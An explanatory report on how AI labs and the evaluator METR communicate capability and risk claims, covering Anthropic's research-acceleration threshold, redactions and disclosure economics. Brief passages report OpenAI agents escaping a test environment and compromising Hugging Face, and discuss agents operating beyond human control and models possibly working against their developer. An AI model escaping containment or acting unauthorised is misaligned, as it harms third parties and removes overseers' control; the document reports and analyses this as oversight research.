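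Meyer also recalls an earlier quarrel in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-authoring a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Altman, too, was reviewing research for its effect on the company's reputation, but he did so after publication.

The second departure was more directly about the content of research. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. WIRED reported in December that his parting message to colleagues described a growing tension on his team between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Sources also said that OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses, and preferred favourable findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Four anonymous people told WIRED that this perceived pullback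 had contributed to at least two departures, as an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* shows. Cunningham declined to comment, and the word "silencing" in eWeek's headline goes further than any of his words that have been made public.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had widened its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024, and that the team's rigorous analysis covered both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause. In an internal message that WIRED obtained, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon said he did not think OpenAI should avoid hard subjects. He argued that, unlike a research institute, OpenAI also puts AI into the world and is therefore "expected to take agency for the outcomes".

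When a company that sells AI publishes a forecast of mass unemployment, people will reasonably ask what it plans to do about it, a question a university economist could leave to others. The company may want an answer ready, which is a reason to delay the paper until it can publish a response with it. But that is not a reason to doubt the findings, and if managers can never agree on a response, the paper may never appear.

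Friedlander's denial and the anonymous complaints could both be accurate, because a team can publish more papers every year while its more pessimistic ones go unpublished. To settle the matter, an outsider would need a list of the studies the team began and what happened to each, which OpenAI has no obligation to publish.

### How freely senior staff speak

By 2026, some of the bleakest statements about OpenAI's work came from its own leadership. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay "An Alien Mind", soon after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In a passage the blogger Simon Willison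 (2026) reproduced, Pachocki called the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously.

OpenAI made a similar admission in its own name. Fortune (2026) describes a company post, with no individual author, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The company wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach a full, aligned version of this. It also gave figures that outsiders could not have collected, such as its median researcher's spending on AI agents, which was more than $600 a day in computing costs by mid-August.

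These statements count against the idea that OpenAI blocks all bad news, but they do not refute Cunningham's colleagues, who were describing a different subject a year earlier and had much less power than a chief scientist.

Dean Ball's case is the clearest because he published his terms. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, which reports to Kwon. In *That Untravell'd World*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that nobody at OpenAI would have "preapproval or editorial discretion" over the newsletter, his X account or his forthcoming book. He could publicly disagree with the company and its leaders, and he said he would not have taken the job otherwise.

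He kept writing in that spirit. In a personal essay that Axios covered in September, he described "self-sovereign" AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and operate beyond human control. On the team's official blog, he discussed the Hugging Face break-in as a case of agents acting in ways their operators had neither anticipated nor authorised. That post, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), opens with a notice that it reflects its author's views and not necessarily OpenAI's.

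Ball's terms are only a limited precedent for capability claims. The exceptions he listed cover litigation, future product releases and other confidential company plans. He is therefore freer to give opinions on policy than to discuss unreleased models, which outsiders know least about. He also had to make independence a condition of taking the job, which suggests that not every employee has it.

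The disclaimer also works better for opinions than for claims about what a model has done. Readers can weigh Ball's argument about the balance of power without caring who employs him. But if an OpenAI employee writes that a model has proved a theorem, readers believe it because the author works at OpenAI, even with a disclaimer that the views are personal.

Pressure on staff can also come from outside the company. White House officials warned OpenAI that hiring Ball could damage its relationship with the administration, according to a New York Post story summarised by SmarterX. OpenAI answered that his job was research, not lobbying. Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's chief executive, doubted that the arrangement would last. Mike Kaput, who wrote the summary, suggested watching for a newsletter that goes quiet or softens. That is sensible, because a lab can silence an employee without reviewing a draft.

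### Papers get more review than posts

The table compares the procedures that these documents and accounts describe.

| What staff want to publish | Who decides | Standard | Type of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: a personal post | The author | No confidential information, no appearance of speaking for Google | Secrecy and reputation |
| Google: a talk on the company's behalf | Manager and communications department | Not stated | Probably secrecy and reputation |
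| Meta: an interview about AI | The company, if its policy requires a request | Meta's requirements and business value | Mainly reputation |
| xAI: a post naming an unreleased model | The company, after publication | No confidential information | Secrecy |
| OpenAI: Ball's newsletter and posts | The author | His own judgement, with exceptions for litigation and confidential plans | None beforehand |
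| Google DeepMind: a "strategic" paper | Several staff members | Whether publication is worthwhile | Secrecy, reportedly also reputation |
| Meta: a FAIR paper | Not stated | Not stated, but Meta worries about helping competitors | Probably secrecy |
| OpenAI: a research paper | Reviewers from "many different angles" | Not stated | Unclear, allegedly reputation |

DeepMind's six months is the only waiting time on record here, and none of the rules or accounts mentions an appeal.

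Labs seem to check papers more strictly than posts before publication, even though a post can reach far more people. But the evidence is skewed, because information about how posts are reviewed comes largely from official codes, while accounts of paper review come largely from people who disliked the process. Researchers whose papers were approved easily had little reason to talk to journalists. Colleagues also read each other's drafts of both posts and papers, even when no policy requires it.

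Stricter review of papers doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. None of these accounts describes a reviewer rerunning a test, searching the literature or asking whether readers will misunderstand a phrase. OpenAI's later paper on the Erdős searches was accurate where Weil's post was false, but publication review may have contributed little to that. The researchers had weeks instead of minutes, room to explain each problem, and Bloom's public correction to learn from.

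Reviewing papers more strictly than staff posts can mislead the public. Suppose a lab's reviewers hold back a paper in which its model scores worse than a rival's, while its staff can still post about the benchmarks on which the model scores better. Readers will think too highly of the model even if every post is true. An accuracy reviewer who sees only the posts would have no reason to object.

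## How outside evaluators check a lab's formal risk reports

An outside evaluator who can see a lab's unpublished results can better challenge its claims. METR has had such access at Anthropic several times. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of the company's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. These reviews are probably the closest thing to an accuracy check that any frontier lab's capability claims now get.

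The clearest example is the claim about how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Anthropic and METR described the speed-up in several documents in 2026. Someone who read only one of them could have concluded, depending on which it was, that the speed-up was modest, close to a danger threshold, or already past it.

### Checks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's own staff check a risk report first. For a 2025 pilot report on *sabotage risk*, the danger that a model acting on its own contributes to a catastrophe, Anthropic showed the unredacted text to its internal Stress-Testing Team, METR and its technical employees. It asked the team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate, and edited the report further after they commented. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could compare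 the public version with the full text.

Anthropic said it cut some passages from that report because they could have helped people misuse its models, and others because they would have revealed commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It gave nearly the same reasons in February 2026. It helps to have an outsider review the commercial cuts, because the company is weighing its own trade secrets against the public's interest in reading them.

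By August 2026 Anthropic had changed the procedure again, listing revisions to the scope of redactions and to the governance and review of risk reports among its policy changes. About two pages of the report were given to a review of the misalignment assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude can read 186 pages in moments and might well spot a contradiction that tired staff miss. But the assessment concerns whether models like Claude could be working against the company, and a model that was doing so might approve a faulty argument, so Claude's criticism is stronger evidence than its approval.

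### The threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets its danger threshold at a doubling in the pace of AI progress, observed or expected, that automation could plausibly explain. A doubling caused by faster growth in computing power or other inputs would not count. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

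Suppose, for example, that Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index of general ability. It would count as a doubling if they now gained 20 points a year, or if the company expected them to. It would not matter whether its researchers felt more productive, or how much of its code AI wrote.

### February: a sound conclusion with weak support

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, describes this argument as resting mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

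METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the sample size, the survey's framing and the coarse answer options. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, and in a survey of 16 people, one answer is more than 6% of the total. METR's own survey that spring, which asked technical staff about their use of AI at work, had 349 respondents.

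METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Anthropic had asked whether a model could fully automate research, but a model that falls well short of that could still make research much faster, which might itself be dangerous. The threshold described above is based on speed, so it covers this case.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests since the model's release had found the model incapable of research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating one. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably true, but it was still an overclaim because it went further than the evidence in the report supported. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was true would have approved it.

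Anthropic planned to revise the public report, so METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that anticipated the changes. It published both and recommended the original version. With only the second, readers would have seen an improved report and a milder review, without knowing how weak the first report was.

### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. In the public version, the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". On the same day, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors about "early signs" of acceleration. It also relayed that Claude wrote a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into its products, and that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

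METR had a private version with more information. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR did its own calculations with the private figures and got 1.97 for one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

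"Less than two" covers a wide range. It would be true if AI made research a barely noticeable 10% faster, and it is also true at 1.97. On the invented index, 1.97 means 19.7 points a year, and the threshold is 20. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. "About two" would have ruled out the low values and made clear to readers that the company might already be past the threshold.

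Anthropic publicly gave a flat denial, but its private text gave an uncertain estimate and warned that the company might already have passed 2. The public statement therefore understated the speed-up with more confidence than Anthropic had, and it omitted the warning that mattered most to anyone asking about the threshold. The wording is reasonably defensible if Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely too high, because its best guess would then have been "not yet".

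METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but disagreed about the early-warning threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed. The review came out almost twelve weeks after Anthropic's August report, a long delay if AI progress really had doubled in speed.

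### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data that no outsider had seen before. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

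Brinsa reports that METR had better access than it expected, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models. It worked from Anthropic's records and what staff told it, so it could more easily catch a wrong conclusion drawn from a test score than a flaw in the test itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

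Outsiders can examine one part of the evidence, an index called AECI. It is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, including models that the company never released. To put those on the same timeline as public models, METR could use the date when most employees got access.

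METR's main estimate is that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If so, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The interval is too narrow for most purposes because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

The estimate ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed. Anyone who builds such an index has to make an assumption of this kind, because they must decide how much harder one task is than another before converting extra solved tasks into extra points. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

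When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would presumably give less reason to distrust the 1.9. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the change. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump.

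METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It called this judgement substantially uncertain. If progress on a hypothetical index rose from 10 points a year to 20, and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have gained 12 points a year without AI. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

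Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), based on an Associated Press report, gave the public a simpler version. It opens with the claim that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without the qualifier "well-specified tasks". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, kept the qualifier and noted that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so nobody knows how well it applies to messier work.

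### Twelve times faster at their desks

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher number in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. They said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Even if the staff were exactly right, 12 and 2 could both be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a project takes 12 weeks, of which staff spend six on their own work and six waiting for training runs. If AI makes the staff 12 times faster, their part shrinks to half a week and the whole project takes six and a half weeks, which is about 1.85 times faster. Even with infinitely fast staff, the project could be at most twice as fast. These numbers are invented, and other splits would give quite different results.

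Readers discussing an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa made the same point about coding. If coding takes half of people's time and the other half can't be shortened or skipped, free and instant code can at most double their output. One reader described testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Researchers at Anthropic may have a similar experience. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. More experiments should produce more discoveries, though probably not in proportion, since people tend to try their best ideas first.

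An employee who posts "AI makes me 12 times faster" may be reporting an honest impression, but a reader who takes the post as a statement about the pace of AI progress will be off by a factor of about six.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic had published other estimates before METR finished. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. A system card for one of the company's Haiku models put it at about 1.7. He writes that adding the latest internal models moved the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Both system cards gave figures below the threshold, but "at least 1.5" was only a lower bound, and a reader could have mistaken it for a comfortable margin.

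According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in early November, in the registration document for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment and the policy, she thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

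"May imminently meet" is an odd phrase for a threshold that a company can meet just by expecting a doubling. If Anthropic had expected one, it would already have met the threshold, so the phrase made sense only if the company thought a doubling was possible but did not yet expect it. Few investors would have read the phrase that closely, and most would have assumed that a measurement was about to come in.

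To go from "may" to "met" within about a week, Anthropic only had to become more confident about its next models, and the existing ones did not have to change. METR published its assessment in between, but that doesn't show it changed the company's mind.

All the statements since August can be true because they cover different periods and use different baselines. Some concern models available in July, and others concern models that do not exist yet. According to Benzinga, the August claim compared Anthropic's research with the same work done without AI. METR compared the company's progress with its own progress between March 2024 and October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress was unusually slow in the period METR chose, it could have doubled since then and still be less than twice the policy's baseline.

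| Date in 2026 | Statement | What someone who read only this might believe |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's risk report: very low risk from automated research | AI has little effect on the pace of research |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report: significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 | The threshold is some way off |
| August | Anthropic's private version: just below 2, plausibly above | The company cannot tell which side of the threshold it is on |
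| September | Opus 5.5 system card: at least 1.5 | There is a comfortable margin |
| Early November | Anthropic's filing: "may imminently meet" the threshold | A measurement could cross the line any day |
| 5 November | METR: about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | Progress has doubled, give or take a lot |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended filing: met, on expected progress | Anthropic has measured a doubling, if the reader misses the explanation |

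The private August version gave the most useful description of where Anthropic stood that summer, but the public did not get to read it.

### Who controls what METR publishes

METR's independence depends partly on what a lab can do to its text, and the terms have varied a lot even within 2026.

Companies have had a say in how METR's tests of their models are described in system cards. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR disclosed all this at the top of its summary. Readers who saw only METR's name in a system card might have assumed the test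 was more independent.

METR kept more control over its study of four companies in spring 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each approve which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. METR states at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

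Anthropic had the strongest powers over METR's October review of the misalignment section, including a veto, but did not use them. Jurkovic and colleagues made small wording changes and improved their methodology in response to the company's comments, but kept all their conclusions. They expected different terms to apply to future work because Anthropic had just announced a new arrangement.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It couldn't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Six METR staff moved into its offices with company laptops and access to internal tools, much as bank regulators place resident examiners in the largest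 banks. Dmytro Sizov reports that Anthropic gave up its veto (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). It can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

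| METR's work | Anthropic's power over METR's text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company study, spring 2026 | Approve disclosure of its non-public evidence, no editorial control | No important redactions, except where METR notes them |
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Review and edit, with METR's sign-off | Published in Anthropic's system card |
| Misalignment review, October | Veto, and redact any part | No redactions, minor changes |
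| Acceleration assessment, November | Redact any non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |
| Terms announced in October | Redact in narrow categories, no veto | METR may criticise redactions |

The terms of the November assessment were much broader than the "narrow categories" of the October announcement, probably because METR had begun the work in August. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

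Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged on X that they made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible. A detailed account of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic would help any rival move faster, which people who fear a race between labs should not want. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing text was dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

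METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". It tried to compensate with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR also wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together, so seeing it would not have settled everything for readers. A second group of experts would help most with ambiguous evidence like this, but only METR and Anthropic have seen it.

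The redactions did the most harm to the forecast. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. If that is right, it matters more than whether the present figure is 1.7 or 2.1. Outsiders can debate the benchmark trend, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. He thought the redactions were acceptable in exchange for getting the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress ask for the full version, and subpoena it if necessary.

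## How overclaiming and underclaiming distort the perception of risk

Readers who estimate risk from a lab's announcements, or from its silence, need to know how often the lab announces dangerous capabilities that turn out not to be real and how often it keeps quiet about real ones. They almost never know either rate, and a wrong guess can make their estimate of the risk several times too high or too low.

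### What an announcement is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab's new model can break into well-defended computer systems by itself. Statisticians call this starting estimate the *prior*. The lab announces such a capability 90% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it is not, perhaps because a test was faulty. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance that the capability is real once the lab has announced it:

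> chance it is real = (prior × announcement rate when real) ÷ overall announcement rate

The part in brackets is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. The lab also makes a false announcement in 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, of all cases, so its overall announcement rate is 0.26. Dividing 0.18 by 0.26 gives 69%.

Counting cases gives the same answer and is easier to follow. In 1,000 situations like this one, the capability is real in 200 and not real in 800. The table compares three invented labs. The careful lab is the one just described. The careless lab announces real capabilities as often as the careful lab, but it also announces the capability in 60% of the cases where it is not real. The secretive lab makes as few false announcements as the careful lab but announces only 45% of real capabilities.

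| What the reader sees | Cases where it is real | Cases where it is not | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement from the careful lab | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Announcement from the careless lab | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| Silence from the careful lab | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| Silence from the secretive lab | 110 | 720 | 13% |

The careless lab reports just as many real dangers as the careful one, but its announcements raise a reader's estimate of the risk only from 20% to 27%. Silence can mislead even more, because a reader who believes that the secretive lab reports 90% of real capabilities will put the risk at 2.7% when it is about 13%.

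Careless labs also make careful ones harder to believe. Suppose a careful lab and a careless lab each face 1,000 such situations, and readers can't tell the labs apart. Together they make 920 announcements, of which 360 are true, so a reader should give each announcement a 39% chance of being right. The careful lab's announcements actually have a 69% chance of being right, but the lab can't close that gap by being more careful. This is perhaps the best argument for a standard of review that all labs share.

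Real statements are often not clear-cut. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" fell between an announcement and silence, and readers had to guess how close to 2 the company meant.

### When talk is free

The labs in that example have fixed habits, but real ones choose their words to influence people. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a reader can learn from a source that does this. In the paper's model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends the receiver a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Each understands the other's incentives, which overlap but don't quite match. Economists call messages *cheap talk* when sending them has no direct effect on either one's payoff and the receiver cannot check them.

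Crawford and Sobel proved that, in such a situation, the sender will at best divide the possible values into ranges and reveal only which range contains the true value.

In an invented example, a lab's model has a capability score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Readers want to guess the score correctly, while the lab wants them to guess 10 points too high. If readers believed the exact scores the lab reported, the lab would always add 10. Readers would learn to subtract 10, the lab would start adding 20, and so on, until readers could learn nothing from the reported scores.

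A lab that wants to exaggerate can still be believed if its message is vague enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the lab wants readers to guess 10 points above its true score. It says "low" if the score is under 30 and "high" otherwise, and readers guess the middle of the range, which is 15 or 65. A lab with a score of 29 wants readers to guess 39. That is 24 points from the "low" guess and 26 from the "high" one, so the lab honestly says "low". A lab with a score of 31 wants them to guess 41, which is closer to the "high" guess, so it honestly says "high". The lab gains nothing by lying, but readers learn only whether the score is under 30. If the lab wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, readers could no longer trust even these two words.

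Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explain that a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything, but talk conveys no information when their interests are directly opposed.

If labs are anything like this, a post like "a big step up" may be about as informative as a post without evidence can be. Asking staff to post precise numbers would not help much unless someone could check them.

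A false claim always carries some risk for the person who makes it. Kevin Weil, for example, was publicly ridiculed within days of his false Erdős post. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, at one end of a continuum. At the other end, people can withhold information but cannot lie.

### When silence should reveal the truth

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently studied what buyers infer when a seller withholds information. Grossman's paper was about warranties and product quality. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that anything a salesman leaves out would make his product look worse.

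Suppose five labs have tested their models for danger and got scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, where 50 is the most dangerous. Each lab wants to look safe. If all stay silent, readers assume that each has the average score, 30. The labs with 10 and 20 look worse than they are, so they publish. Readers now assume that the remaining three average 40, so the lab with 30 publishes too. The average of the last two is 45, so the lab with 40 publishes. Only the lab with 50 is still silent, and readers correctly infer its score. Economists call this *unravelling*.

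If voluntary disclosure worked in practice, nobody would need to force labs to disclose anything. But it needs strong assumptions. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) list two: (1) the sender always has the information and the audience knows this, and (2) disclosure costs nothing. The audience must also be able to verify what the sender discloses and know which way the sender wants to mislead it.

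Frontier labs often fail to meet these conditions. Their tests can be inconclusive, and conclusive evidence may be too sensitive to publish. Suppose eight of ten labs have safe models and two have dangerous ones, but only four of the safe labs can publish proof, and they do. Two of the six silent labs have dangerous models, so the chance that a silent lab's model is dangerous is one in three. If all eight safe labs could publish proof and did, only the two with dangerous models would be silent. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case, in which a seller whose information is sometimes inconclusive can keep quiet about a bad product and let buyers suppose that he doesn't know its quality.

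Verification can also cost too much. In the example with five labs, suppose that a lab minds the cost of proving its score as much as it would mind looking 12 points more dangerous. The labs with scores of 10 and 20 still publish. The lab with a score of 30 would look only 10 points safer by publishing, so it stays silent, as do the two more dangerous labs. Readers then assume that all three have a score of 40, which makes the most dangerous lab look 10 points safer than it is.

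Investors like to hear that a model is powerful, while regulators may worry if it is, so a lab that says nothing about a model's capabilities could be hiding either a weak model or a dangerous one.

An outside evaluator can restore some of these conditions without publishing the secrets. When METR tells readers that a lab has removed evidence from a review, they know that the evidence exists and can ask why it is missing, which they couldn't do if the lab had never mentioned it.

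### Most forecasters guessed too low

The examples above use invented numbers, and the theorems hold only under their assumptions, but researchers have measured how well people's expectations of AI matched what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

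| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd, more bullish than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd, well above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
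| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none that are large | None that are large |

The worst forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which carry million-dollar rewards, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a regular survey of experts, gave a median chance of 60% that AI would solve one or substantially help solve one by 2040.

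That report also noted that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what lab leaders were warning about. Todd found that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that a good rule was to assume anything they promised in six months would take six to 18. Dismissing the leaders' forecasts as hype would have been less accurate.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports median forecasts that were mostly close. Forecasters expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where they predicted 62% and AI reached 82%. Some people expected too much progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very fast progress and found that actual progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They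 later raised this estimate to about 75%.

Todd attributes his own missed forecasts to two ordinary errors. It was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, and he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasters can make both mistakes even if every lab publishes everything it knows, so the missed forecasts don't show that labs had been hiding what their models could do. More disclosure might have helped, but nobody has measured by how much.

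### Papers about older models

Academic papers could correct the public's picture of AI, but many test outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor first posted their *Frontier Lag* audit in May 2026 and revised it in September. They collected 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched search terms such as "ChatGPT", and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a practical task. They used a DeepSeek model to extract the details from each title and abstract, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers they could get in full. They also coded a sample by hand to check the model's work.

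In the median paper, the strongest model tested scored 10.45 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best public model at the time of the test. That gap is almost a full generation of models, and it was growing by about four points a year. In about one in eleven of the 2025 papers, the strongest model tested was GPT-3.5 or an older model.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume that testing took place 180 days before publication, because only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave a test date. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

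The abstracts make the problem worse. About half draw conclusions about "AI" in general, and the odds of an abstract doing so have risen by about 23% a year. Only 2.2% of the abstracts on models with a reasoning mode disclose whether it was on, compared with about a fifth of the full texts. An official who reads only the abstract will therefore rarely learn how the model was set up.

These papers probably make AI look weaker than it is, because newer models usually score higher, but the audit does not prove it. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests on newer models, and they warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference.

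### Distrust of the labs

People can also underestimate AI because they don't believe the labs. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI, he remarked that people often dismiss the industry's statements about fast progress as hype. That would be sensible if they thought all labs were like the careless one above. Brundage knew both OpenAI and the policy world well, but his remark is one insider's observation, unsupported by data.

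The usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company at first withheld the full version because it feared misuse, and gave some news outlets limited access to a demonstration. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academics thought the danger was overblown and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released part of the model and, months later, all of it.

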